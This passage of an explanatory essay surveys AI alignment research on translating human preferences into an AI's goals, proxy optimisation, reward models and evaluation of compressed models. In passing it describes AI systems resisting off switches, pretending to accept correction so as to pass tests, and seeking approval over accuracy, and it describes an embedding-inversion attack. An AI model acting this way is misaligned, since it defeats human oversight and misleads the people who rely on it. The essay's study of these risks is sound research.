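The second suggestion would require only one translation, since nobody would need to replace a final ontology. Someone would still have to work out how to translate ideas like "warm room" into mathematical structures, and knowing the right target language is not enough to do that.

### Who makes the first translation?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made this the central problem of alignment in *Alignment as Translation* (2020). He imagined computing power and data becoming almost free. Software could then have a nearly perfect model of the physical world, down to the molecules, and answer any question asked in those terms. But people want things like cats and oak trees. Nothing in the molecular model connects the word "cat" with the cells that make up a cat, so someone has to translate what people want into the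 model's terms.

Wentworth compared the ways of doing this to ways of translating English into Korean. Programmers now translate by hand. Better tools would be like a dictionary, but anyone who could write a dictionary entry for "tree" in terms of molecules would have solved most of the problem already. Showing the machine examples is like pointing at trees and saying "tree" to Korean speakers who do not know they are in a language lesson and may well misunderstand the purpose of the pointing. Paying them for correct translations requires a way to tell which translations are correct.

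Before an AI can translate what people mean, it must receive the instruction to do so, and "translate what I mean" is itself a high-level human idea. Wentworth thought that having the AI translate reduced the problem to conveying a single phrase, something like "please learn this language", after which examples could supply the rest. People cannot ask the AI to translate that phrase, because it cannot interpret a request for translation until it has the phrase. Early programmers faced a similar difficulty: a compiler written in its own language needs another compiler to translate it, so they had to write the first ones by other means.

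One reader objected that an AI would probably have concepts at many levels, as people do. Wentworth agreed that this was likely for systems with limited data and computing power, but replied that it makes translation easier only if the AI's higher-level concepts resemble human ones. Finding out whether they do, he said, means studying how such concepts arise from the lower level. Another reader hoped that a rough first translation could help people make a better one, but Wentworth doubted it would get them past the original difficulty.

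Language models have since made part of this easier. They learn a usable concept of an oak tree from human writing, and people can ask them for a translation in plain English. This provides a shared vocabulary, but Wentworth's point about payment still applies. Training that rewards translations people approve of may produce a model that aims for approval rather than accuracy, and people may approve of a wrong translation when they cannot check it.

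### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that more evidence would not resolve the difficulty with translation. He imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing cannot settle which is meant, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage.

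The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but to ask this, the linguist must already have a translation for "is the same as". If the phrase means "belongs to the same animal as", a speaker who talks about rabbit parts will give the same answers as one who talks about rabbits. A change in how the linguist translates one word can always make up for a change in another.

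In his thesis of the indeterminacy of translation, Quine concluded that several translation manuals could all fit everything a language's speakers would ever say or do, yet give incompatible translations of the same sentences. He thought there was no further fact about what the speakers mean that would make one manual the correct one.

This would be a problem for Nesov's proposal, because the meaning of a preference would not exist, rather than merely being unknown. Every translation manual would count as faithful, just as every target program counts as a faithful translation of a C program with undefined behaviour. The choice of manual could matter, because the two maps in the two-room example lead to opposite actions.

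Quine's own example is less alarming. An AI that used either manual consistently would protect the same rabbits. But if it mixed them, for example by taking "gavagai" from the manual about stages and "as many as possible" from the one about rabbits, it might keep a single rabbit alive for a very long time instead of letting many rabbits live. Checking each word separately wouldn't reveal the mistake, since each translation comes from an acceptable manual.

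Quine also limited his evidence to what people say and do in observable circumstances. A translator of preferences could look inside both the person and the AI, but this extra evidence helps only if the two share some structure.

### Concepts that every good model must contain

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from Quine's related point that two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal workings. They ask when one agent can be sure that its concept also exists, in some form, inside another agent's model.

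Suppose a factory fills two boxes with tea from the same batch, either green or black, and stamps each box with its own random serial number. Alice explains the contents with a hidden variable, the type of tea. This variable meets two conditions:

```
mediation:    if you know the type, one box tells you nothing more about the other
redundancy:   you can find out the type from either box alone
```

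A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The serial number on the first box isn't one, because nobody can learn it by examining the second box.

Suppose Bob makes the same predictions as Alice but doesn't have the concept of a type of tea. He explains the boxes by which of ten fields the leaves came from. His variable must also satisfy mediation, meaning that it accounts for everything the boxes have in common. The boxes always match in type, so if knowing the field left the type uncertain, Bob could still learn something about one box by opening the other, which would violate mediation. The field must therefore determine the type, so Bob's model already contains Alice's concept. Her model doesn't necessarily contain his, since many fields might grow green tea.

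Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice has this guarantee for every variable Bob might use if and only if her own variable is a natural latent. The "only if" half holds because Bob could use everything about the first box as his variable, or everything about the second, and each choice satisfies mediation. Alice's concept is present in both cases only if she can work it out from either box alone, which is the redundancy condition.

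The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always reveals the majority in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). The theorem implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

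Temperature is another of their examples, and it suggests a way to resolve the ontological crisis of de Blanc's thermostat. Any reasonably large piece of a gas reveals the temperature, and distant pieces have almost nothing else in common. A quantum model that explains why the pieces agree must therefore contain the temperature in some form, whether or not it includes atoms.

This is a good reply to Quine for some concepts, but it requires the two agents to agree on how to divide up what they observe and on what they predict about those parts. Natural latents also do not always exist, and many things people care about seem unlikely to be natural latents. For example, a patient's consent to an operation may have left a trace only in one conversation, in which case it can't be inferred from any other part of the world. The theorem also proves only that Bob's variable determines Alice's, and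 doesn't provide a way to find the concept in his model. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

### Translation without a dictionary

It might be possible to find the correspondence from structure alone. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked whether people could translate sperm whale calls, for which nobody has example translations. Their method considers many possible translators and picks the one whose output is most plausible as English.

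They illustrate it with three Welsh sentences and four English ones:

| Welsh | English |
|---|---|
| bwytaodd siarc siarc | sharks eat salmon |
| bwytaodd eog bennog | salmon eat herring |
| bwytaodd siarc eog | sharks eat sharks |
| | herring eat mysidacea |

"Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English. "Eog" is the other word that appears with "siarc", so it must be salmon, and "bennog" must be herring.

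The solution depends heavily on the first Welsh sentence, in which a shark eats sharks. Without it, we know only that siarc eats eog and eog eats bennog. These words could mean shark, salmon and herring, but they could equally well mean salmon, herring and mysidacea (small shrimp-like animals). Both translators produce only true English sentences, so rereading the two remaining Welsh sentences can't show which translator is right.

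More knowledge makes such ties rarer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a bound on the error for randomly generated languages of this kind:

```
error  ≤  constant × [ log n / (α² d)  +  (1/α) × √( r log n / m ) ]

n, r = number of things that the target and source languages can name
d    = average number of facts about each thing
α    = how far the two languages agree on the facts (from 0 to 1)
m    = number of source sentences available
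```

The second term shrinks as the translator receives more sentences. The first term comes from ties that would remain even with unlimited data, so it shrinks only when there are more facts about each thing or when speakers of the two languages agree on more of those facts. In small simulations, the translations also became more accurate as the source language named more things. The bounds ignore how much computation is needed to find the best translator.

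Real languages provide more of these clues than the Welsh example does. A translator that wrongly turned "reef" into "ocean basin" would soon produce odd sentences about sea turtles in the deep ocean. When Goldwasser and colleagues made this change in the first paragraph of a short text and left the second unchanged, GPT-3 assigned the whole text a probability about 10,000 times lower.

This should make human preferences easier to translate than Quine's argument suggests, because people have many connected beliefs about what they value. But plausibility is an indirect test of a translation. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

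### Do AI models have enough structure in common?

Text embeddings provide a practical test. An embedding is a long list of numbers that an AI model assigns to a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Different models assign completely different numbers to the same sentence. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system called vec2vec that translates one model's embeddings into another's without any matched examples. It learned from a million embeddings from each model, and the two sets came from different texts.

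Vec2vec is trained to meet three requirements. First, its translated embeddings must be hard to distinguish from real ones for a second network trained to tell them apart. Second, an embedding translated into the other model's format and back must return almost unchanged. Third, the distances between embeddings must stay about the same. Wentworth had considered something like the second requirement, in which one group translates a text into Korean, another translates it back, and both are rewarded if the text comes back intact. This requirement is weak on its own, since two groups that consistently swapped "oak" and "elm" would pass. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of the three requirements in a test on one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91 percent to zero.

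Jha and colleagues tested 20 combinations of five text models. They counted a translation as correct if the real embedding closest to it, out of up to 8,192, belonged to the same text. In six combinations, the models were so closely related that their embeddings matched with almost no errors before any translation. The first three rows below cover the other 14.

| Test material | Correct matches |
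|---|---|
| Text like the training data | 82 to 100% |
| Tweets | 53 to 100% |
| Medical records | 1 to 60% |
| Text like the training data, to or from CLIP, a model of images and text | 0 to 72% |

The first row is impressive, since guessing would be right about once in 8,000 tries. The results were much worse when the material was unfamiliar or one of the models had a different kind of training. The training was also unreliable. Only 3 of 15 runs between unrelated models reached 80 percent accuracy in the time allowed, and Jha and colleagues reported the best of several attempts.

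A simpler method, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), soon did better than vec2vec. It grouped the embeddings from each model into about 20 clusters and recorded how similar each cluster was to the others from the same model. It then matched clusters between the models so that the two sets of similarities agreed as closely as possible. Three towns that are 30, 50 and 70 kilometres apart could be matched on two unlabelled maps in the same way. If two of the distances were equal, the distances alone would not distinguish two of the towns. Dar used the matched clusters to find a single rotation-like transformation that got 96 to 100 percent of matches right. The method needed 60,000 sentences and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec had taken between one and seven days on specialised chips.

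*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) retested both methods alongside a new one. On five of ten combinations of models, vec2vec did little or no better than chance. Dar's method was almost perfect on eight, and the new method on all ten. On one combination, Dar's results varied widely between runs, and the paper notes that without any matched pairs there is no signal for choosing the good run. Researchers can identify the best translator because they have the correct answers, which people translating their preferences would not have.

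### How far does the resemblance go?

Jha and colleagues based their work on the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as AI models improve, even text models and image models come to represent the world in the same way. If this were true in general, a very capable AI might end up with an ontology that people could match to their own.

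Some of the evidence that AI models converge on similar representations was an artifact of how researchers measured similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can look more alike by chance. Their embeddings contain more numbers, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data. They also have more layers, which gives more pairs to compare, and researchers often report only the best-matching pair. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that nothing corresponded, and counted only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure between image and text models disappeared. The remaining similarity was in which items are close neighbours, though not in how close they are.

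Other results depend on the comparison. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found nearly the reverse pattern among language models, with strong agreement on overall structure and weaker agreement on neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement weakens as researchers demand a more exact match in distances. According to *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), newer image and text models still become more alike as they improve, provided the captions are clean and informative. They remain much less alike than two models of the same kind. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested for shared meaning between disguised synonyms, which is harder than testing for shared topics, and found a robust signal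 in only one of four models.

These results suggest that structure can determine a translation between systems that learned from similar material, at least for the broad meaning of ordinary text. A brain and an AI that learned from human writing may share a lot, though probably less than two text models do. The resemblance also may not come from the world itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings share a structure, but argues that the Platonic hypothesis never makes clear what they are supposed to converge on. If models resemble one another because they all learned from human text, an AI that learned mainly from its own experiments could drift away from human concepts as it improved.

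### From concepts to goals

Even a perfect match between concepts would not transfer a preference. A burglar and a locksmith have much the same idea of a lock but use it for different ends. Embeddings provide a real example. Jha and colleagues presented vec2vec largely as a security risk, since someone who steals a database of embeddings can translate them into a familiar format and recover some of the content of the original texts. For some pairs of models, this revealed information about as many as 80 percent of a sample of company emails, as judged by another AI model. The attack works because the attacker and the employees mean the same things by the same words.

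A translator of preferences would therefore have to identify which of a person's concepts a preference refers to and how that preference ranks the possibilities. De Blanc's method assumes that programmers have already written both down as a utility function, U. Natural latents and vec2vec address neither.

Matching old concepts to new ones also cannot settle what someone should want when the new ontology contains choices that the old one did not. After relativity, physicists could say exactly how the old idea of time related to the new one. A person who understood that relation and wanted more pleasure over time would still have to decide whose clock mattered. On Nesov's definition, that decision belongs to the person's full reflection, which a map between concepts does not include.

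## Is an almost correct translation good enough?

CompCert's proof can chain 21 passes together because each pass preserves meaning exactly. If no pass adds new behaviour, the whole series adds none, however many passes there are. This does not hold when each pass only almost preserves meaning, because small errors can accumulate. A translation of human preference would probably contain some errors, so it matters how much harm they would do.

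### How small errors add up

Suppose a translation takes 1,000 steps, and each has a 0.999 chance of being right, independently of the others:

```
chance that all 1,000 steps are right  =  0.999^1000  ≈  0.37
```

At least one step is therefore wrong about 63 percent of the time. For the whole translation to be right 99 percent of the time, each step would need about a 0.99999 chance of being right. These figures assume that the steps fail independently. If all the steps fail on the same rare inputs, the chance that the whole translation is right stays at 0.999, but if no two steps ever fail together, it falls to zero.

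This calculation treats any error as a failure, which is often too strict. Some errors cancel out. If each of 1,000 steps moves a number up or down by 1 at random, the result is typically off by about 32, not 1,000. People can also find and repair errors. If a checker catches 99 percent of the wrong steps and the translator corrects them, the whole translation is right about 99 percent of the time.

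When preferences are translated, the errors might not cancel out or be caught by a checker. Errors that come from a single false assumption tend to point in the same direction, and a checker needs something correct to compare with, which may not be available. A powerful AI could also make the errors matter more, because if it searches for the outcome with the highest score, it will tend to find outcomes that score highly by mistake.

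In the 2010 thread, Nesov said that getting exactly the right preference was too "brittle" a condition to test by experiment. Another preference might give the same results in every case people try but different results in other cases. rwallace objected that the kind of AI Nesov described could recycle its makers into paperclips because of one wrong line in its utility function. Both assumed that giving such an AI an almost correct preference could be disastrous.

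### Can a 95 percent solution improve itself?

Wentworth's *Alignment as Translation* led to a long argument on this point with Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research. Shah liked framing alignment as translation but doubted that translation was the central problem. If bad translation were the main danger, he argued, people could give the AI an off switch and an undo button. He thought these would fail mainly when an AI was optimising for something, because it might then stop people from using them.

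Wentworth replied that an AI, like a nuclear weapon, could be dangerous without optimising for anything. It would only need to be able to make large, irreversible changes quickly and sometimes do things its users didn't expect. Many valuable jobs are also fast or irreversible, and "reversible" is itself a human idea that someone would have to translate.

Shah estimated that making AI slow and reversible would remove about 95 percent of the problems. People could then use the resulting AI to design a better one, which might remove 99 percent, and so on. Wentworth expected most of the value and risk to lie in the remaining 5 percent. A product that handled 95 percent of cases might deliver only 10 percent of the value. It might therefore give its makers so little help that the next version handled only 96 percent of cases, and the one after that 96.5 percent.

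The two sequences differ in how much of the remaining problem each round removes. Going from 95 to 99 percent removes four fifths of it, and four rounds at that rate, starting from 95 percent, would leave fewer than one case in 10,000. Going from 95 to 96 percent removes a fifth, and the next round removes even less. Neither Shah nor Wentworth had data on which sequence was more likely.

Wentworth's deeper objection was that if people have only enough information to specify what they want to within 5 percent, using it more cleverly won't reduce the error. They need a new source of correct answers. Shah thought they could get one by trying things, seeing whether the AI did what they wanted, and unplugging it if it didn't. Wentworth answered that the hard cases are the ones where a translation nearly always works, so people would rarely see it fail. Shah also noticed that if people relied on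 trials, an AI could never do anything completely new without a human there to check. That seemed wrong to Shah, who could not explain why.

In *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, Wentworth imagined a fire insurer that studies every big fire and prevents that kind from recurring. After some decades it has eliminated 95 percent of the fires, but the rare ones that could bankrupt it are as likely as before, and it now gets fewer warnings. A self-driving car might have a similar problem if its failures came from unusual interactions among six of its 100 subsystems. Wentworth counted a trillion possible combinations. There are about 1.2 billion different sets of six, which is still far too many to fix one by one.

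Commenters pointed out that an insurer's losses are limited, and that having many ways to fail doesn't make failure likely. Wentworth accepted that most long tails are many unrelated problems with limited consequences, but made an exception for threats to human survival, where a single rare event could be decisive.

Shah found the post somewhat persuasive and accepted that testing and reversibility might not be enough, but still preferred to think in terms of reliability thresholds. A product that fails 0.1 percent of the time might win 1 percent of its market, one that fails 0.01 percent of the time might win half, and one that fails 0.001 percent of the time might win nearly all of it. In some fields, ordinary testing can achieve the required reliability.

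Shah also distinguished clumsy mistakes, which could well kill people, from an AI competently working against people, and thought only the latter was likely to cause an existential catastrophe. An AI that competent would have to handle new situations very well, so it should also handle rare ones well. Wentworth called this roughly the right reply, but pointed out that an AI could predict everything perfectly and still have the wrong instructions. Even so, he put the chance of alignment happening by default at 20 percent or more. By the end, both thought that people could not rely on alignment happening by default, which is a weaker claim than saying that an almost correct translation will probably fail.

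### Leaving out something people value

Wentworth and Shah argued mostly from analogies. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed a mathematical model of one kind of error, in which an AI's goal omits something people care about.

Suppose an AI divides 24 units of water between a town and a wetland, which need 10 units each. Let x be the town's surplus and y the wetland's, with negative numbers for a shortage. The harm to each doubles with every unit it loses:

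```
limit:        x + y ≤ 4,   with x and y no lower than −10
true value:   U(x, y) = −2^(−x) − 2^(−y)
AI's goal:    make x as large as possible
```

The wetland begins with all the spare water, and the AI gradually moves water to the town:

| Town's surplus (x) | Wetland's surplus (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.06 |
| 7 | −3 | −8.01 |
| 14 | −10 | −1,024.00 |

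The first two units do some good, so the AI would look helpful in an early test. It then keeps going until the wetland is dry. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a process settles on a final state, everything the goal omits ends up at its lowest possible level.

How bad this is depends on the shape of people's values and on what is physically possible. In the model, more of anything people care about always increases value and uses more of some limited resource, with no sudden jumps in either. Suppose that, for every amount u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Then changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this condition holds if and only if pursuing each incomplete goal of this kind eventually lowers value to any chosen level, provided that an omitted good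 can fall far enough.

The water example meets the condition, because a severe shortage in either place is terrible and the total supply limits both surpluses. A legal minimum for the wetland would limit the damage. The damage would also be limited if the town's supply depended on a healthy wetland, but the model rules this out by assuming that having more of one good never makes it easier to have more of another.

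### Including everything, but getting it slightly wrong

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when it is harmful to pursue a proxy, meaning a substitute for what people value. Neth objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers only proxies that leave out some of what people value, when a proxy could also include all of it in a simplified form.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that pass a demanding test of similarity to human values. They call a proxy catastrophic if, as an AI's power to optimise for it increases without limit, expected human value falls to its lowest possible level. This has to happen whatever the starting point and whichever way the AI optimises. A proxy is "η-catastrophic" if human value ends up at or below some level η. They asked when such a proxy could pass the test in three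 kinds of world:

| World | What the test guarantees | When a harmful proxy can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| N possible states, valued from 0 to 1 | The proxy and human values differ in at most a fraction β of states | If no state is perfect (worth 1) and not all are equally good: a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when β ≥ 1/N. If people assign at least three different values and P states are perfect: exactly when β ≥ (P + 1)/N |
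| A continuous, bounded space of states, with continuous values that reach both 0 and 1 | The chance of a difference greater than α is less than β, for states drawn from any probability density | A catastrophic proxy can always pass, however small α and β are, as long as they are above zero |
| States described by a list of things people value, with bounded possibilities | The proxy depends on the same list, and both it and human value are continuous and rise strictly with every item | An η-catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when people value some state on the frontier at η or less |

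In the first world, a single mistake can make a proxy catastrophic if no state is perfect. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that controls two railway switches, which gives four possible settings. People value them at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains crash. A proxy could match the first three values exactly but give the crash a 1. With 20 switches there would be 1,048,576 settings, and the AI could still aim for the worst one if its proxy were wrong about that setting alone. If many settings are perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about all of those too, which makes it easier to exclude.

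The proof for the continuous world uses the same idea. A proxy can follow human values closely almost everywhere but have a narrow spike at the worst state. However strict the test, the spike can be narrow enough for the proxy to pass. Testing the worst state directly would rule out total catastrophe, but a proxy could still pass and lead to a state almost as bad.

In the third world, the frontier consists of the states where nobody can get more of one good without giving up some of another. In the water example, these are the states where x + y = 4. An AI that maximises 2x + y values water for both the town and the wetland, but it values the town's water twice as much, so it still dries out the wetland. The state it chooses has a true value of about −1,024. The worst possible value is −2,048, when both places are dry, so this proxy is only partially catastrophic. Cross and colleagues also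 proved that total catastrophe is possible for some pair of values and proxy exactly when the possibilities, including their boundary, contain a state that is better in some respect and worse in another than each other state. They consider such worlds possible but not very natural.

All three results show that a harmful proxy can exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and say the spiked proxy in their proof is not natural. If training favours simple goals, it may rarely produce a goal with an isolated mistake about a train crash. But how simple a goal is depends on the language used to describe it, as was also true of Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations of behaviour.

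A translation with small errors is much safer if its error has a limit in every state, and not just in most of them. Let f be the true value of a state and g the AI's estimate of it, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If b is the best state and c is the state the AI chooses, then:

```
f(c)  ≥  g(c) − ε        the estimate for c is at most ε too high
      ≥  g(b) − ε        the AI chose c because g(c) is at least g(b)
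      ≥  f(b) − 2ε       the estimate for b is at most ε too low
```

The AI's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one, however powerful the AI is. These limits add up over several steps. If 1,000 steps each add an error of at most 0.00001, the total error is at most 0.01, so the loss is at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The translation then doesn't have to be exact, but a proof would have to cover every state, as a compiler proof does, because testing a sample of states could miss the spike.

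### How much would people have to specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about human values a safe goal must contain. They consider an AI that understands its environment and pursues a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes. Their main theorem gives a minimum number of bits:

```
bits needed  ≥  D(s, z) / a

s = the average true value required for safety
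z = the average true value from optimising the best goal chosen without
    knowing what people want, plus half its standard deviation
a = the highest chance, for any single outcome, that a capable AI could
    bring it about, averaged over possible environments
D(s, z) = s log₂(s/z) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − z))
```

The division by a reflects the need for the goal to identify more than one good outcome. A goal that identifies only one is useless if the AI can't bring that outcome about.

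With s = 0.5, z = 0.01 and a = one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, smaller than many photographs. If a is one in a trillion, the minimum is about 0.3 terabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that a safe goal might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures don't follow from the theorem, and nobody has measured the quantities they depend on.

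The theorem also assumes that each outcome's value is independent of the other outcomes' values and of what the AI can do. Under this assumption, an AI that learned that people dislike one future full of torture would know nothing about how they value another. Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result for groups of outcomes whose members all have the same value. They argue that a group might be as hard to reach as any of its members. But if a good group were as broad as "everyone is healthy and free", and an AI could nearly always reach it, the minimum in the example would be only two or three bits. Human values probably fall between these extremes, because people judge similar futures similarly but sometimes care a lot about a small difference.

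### Limiting and correcting the AI

In the water example, an AI that stopped after moving two units would reach the best possible result even though its goal was badly incomplete. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They assume a finite number of outcomes and policies, and that the policies people would choose without further information sometimes differ in how well they turn out. Then, however few bits people can provide, some goal pursued with some limited amount of optimisation does better on average than those policies. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right amount, and someone who measured only the town's water would see no reason to stop at two units.

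Cross and colleagues suggest considering quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few percent of actions instead of always taking the best. Imagine 100,000 equally likely plans, one of which is a disaster that wrongly ranks first under the AI's goal. An ordinary optimiser picks it every time. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it. But over 1,000 such independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is again about 63 percent. The method also relies on the original plans being mostly safe, and it gives up some of the benefits of a very capable AI.

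Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two other remedies. In the first, the AI leaves unchanged everything that its goal omits. Any progress towards the goal is then a real improvement, as long as the goal measures the included goods correctly. But protecting things that nobody has listed is difficult, and in the water example the AI could not act, because any water for the town has to come from the wetland.

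Their second remedy is for people to revise the goal regularly, telling the AI to work on whatever would currently benefit most from extra resources. In the water example, they should direct it to the town until both surpluses reach 2, then turn it off. People need to know only which change would help most at the moment and don't have to specify their whole preference. The guarantee requires smooth values with diminishing returns, an AI that wastes nothing, and changes slow enough for people to react. Without the assumption about waste, the safest choice in the worst case is to turn the AI off immediately. The AI must also not interfere with the revisions, as Shah originally worried optimisers would.

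Marklund and colleagues likewise expect continued learning to help. Their theorems cover goals that people fix in advance, but an AI could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and learn from people's reactions to its actions. Even a large initial error could then be harmless if the AI noticed its uncertainty before doing anything irreversible.

Shah hoped that a mostly aligned AI could become more aligned over time, but had not fit this idea into the picture of alignment as translation. Wentworth suggested that it might depend on conveying one instruction, to treat all other instructions as evidence of what people want. If the AI received that instruction correctly, it could recover from many other mistakes. If it could not correct itself adequately, people might have to start again with a new AI. A single instruction is much less to convey than a whole preference, but Nesov's doubt about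 experiments still applies, because an AI that only pretended to accept correction could pass the same tests.

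## Do trained AI systems already take on values nobody has spelled out?

Wentworth's idea of conveying one instruction correctly works only if an AI both understands the instruction and acts on it. Rob Bensinger, a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, distinguished these conditions in a 2013 LessWrong essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". He argued that a machine might know exactly what people meant by "be good to us" and still pursue whatever goal its programmers had written. By the time the machine could see that they had written the wrong goal, correcting the mistake would not serve that goal. Bensinger was replying to critics who had argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know what people meant.

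Bensinger compared two plans. In the first, programmers build a machine that can work out what any human sentence means, then tell it to satisfy their preferences. In the second, which is close to Nesov's, they program it directly to discover human preferences and act on them. The first plan may not be easier, even though language seems less mysterious than value. Bensinger thought brains might encode different kinds of meaning in different ways, so that no single method could read them all. Working out what someone means by "a good outcome" may also require knowing how their beliefs and values work, so the first plan might need the understanding it was supposed to make unnecessary.

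One commenter proposed giving the AI two goals, to understand English and to obey the instruction to be friendly. The AI would fill in the details of "friendly" as its English improved, and people could test its understanding along the way. Bensinger answered that the programmers would have to get those first goals right without the finished AI's help.

### What did language models change?

Language models learn how people use a word like "happiness" from enormous amounts of text, so no programmer has to define it. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. They had said it would be hard to write down a function that scores outcomes roughly as a human would, though they had never said that a very intelligent AI would fail to understand people. GPT-4 came close to providing such a function.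 People could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer, and it generally did what users intended, even when their literal words meant something else.

Yudkowsky replied that the hard part had always been getting the right values into an AI's preferences, not predicting human judgements. He said the complexity of human values mattered because it made them a small target to hit. Another reader suggested that the target had become easier to specify, since a short piece of code could now ask GPT what is good. A third objected that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and that nobody thinks this would solve the problem.

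The comparison with the phone call slightly understates how useful language models are, because a program can consult a model millions of times while it plans. But small errors also matter most in that situation, as Cross and colleagues' example of the railway switches showed.

The two sides also disagreed about whether GPT-4 has preferences. One participant asked what evidence could show that it predicts human preferences without sharing them. Another thought that language models already care about people's wishes to some extent, and that the real question is whether they would still care if they were much more capable and under much more pressure. That participant would have been reassured by a model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules.

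Even on the favourable reading, GPT-4 did not have preference in Nesov's sense. Barnett used the judgements of ordinary people as the standard, and said explicitly that this was not an idealised version of human values. But language models show that people can pass on a great deal of moral judgement without spelling it out, which was one of the less believable parts of Nesov's 2010 proposal.

### How feedback moves judgements into a model

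A language model trained only to predict text will continue a request in any plausible way, including with more requests. To make it helpful, developers usually train it on human feedback. People pick the better of two answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. The developers then train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

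The standard formula for the reward model is:

```
chance that people prefer A to B  =  1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))
```

If people prefer A to B 75 percent of the time, A's score must be about 1.1 higher than B's. If they also prefer B to C 75 percent of the time, A's score must be about 2.2 higher than C's, and the formula predicts that they will prefer A to C 90 percent of the time. If they actually prefer A to C only 60 percent of the time, no set of scores can fit all three comparisons.

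Circular preferences, which rwallace mentioned in 2010, make this more obvious. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 75 percent of the time. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the reward model treats the three answers as equally good. That may be a reasonable way to handle the conflict, but it follows from the assumption that every answer has a single score, and nobody chose it as an account of what people want.

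OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early success with this method in 2022. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The people giving feedback didn't have to explain their choices, and the developers didn't have to turn those choices into rules.

This differs from a compiler's translation because nobody has defined what the human judgements mean or shown that each kind of judgement has a correct counterpart in the network. McCarthy and Painter could prove their compiler correct for sums they had never seen because it handled every sum by the same rule. A reward model has to match people only on the comparisons in its training data. If the more accurate answer in every comparison is also the longer one, scoring answers by word count fits the data as well as scoring them by accuracy. The network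 could learn either, depending on how it generalises, and the difference appears only when the best answer to a question is short.

Feedback also contains raters' mistakes. A rater who picks a confident wrong answer because they can't check it provides the same kind of data as a rater who knows the subject. The choices alone do not show which are errors, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest.

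### The same score with different answers

Even if nobody can say exactly what a model has learned, developers might hope to preserve it when they change the model. They often compress a finished model to run on cheaper hardware, for example through quantization, which stores each of the model's numbers less precisely. They then usually check that the compressed model scores about the same as the original on standard tests.

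*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) showed that this check can miss large changes. After compression, some of a model's answers went from right to wrong and a similar number went from wrong to right, so accuracy hardly changed. Dutta and colleagues recommended reporting the percentage of these "flips" alongside accuracy. The compressed models were also significantly worse at writing free-form answers.

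The problem is still common. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of them, but got different questions right in 128 of those. The share of questions that only one model got right was typically about five times the difference in accuracy.

In one of Singh's own experiments, two methods of compressing the same model scored 74.28 and 73.70 percent on 1,000 maths problems. The scores differ by just 0.58 points, but only the first compressed model was right on about 9.1 percent of the problems, and only the second on 8.5 percent. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the model's numbers. Changing that sample reversed which method did better in five of eight such comparisons.

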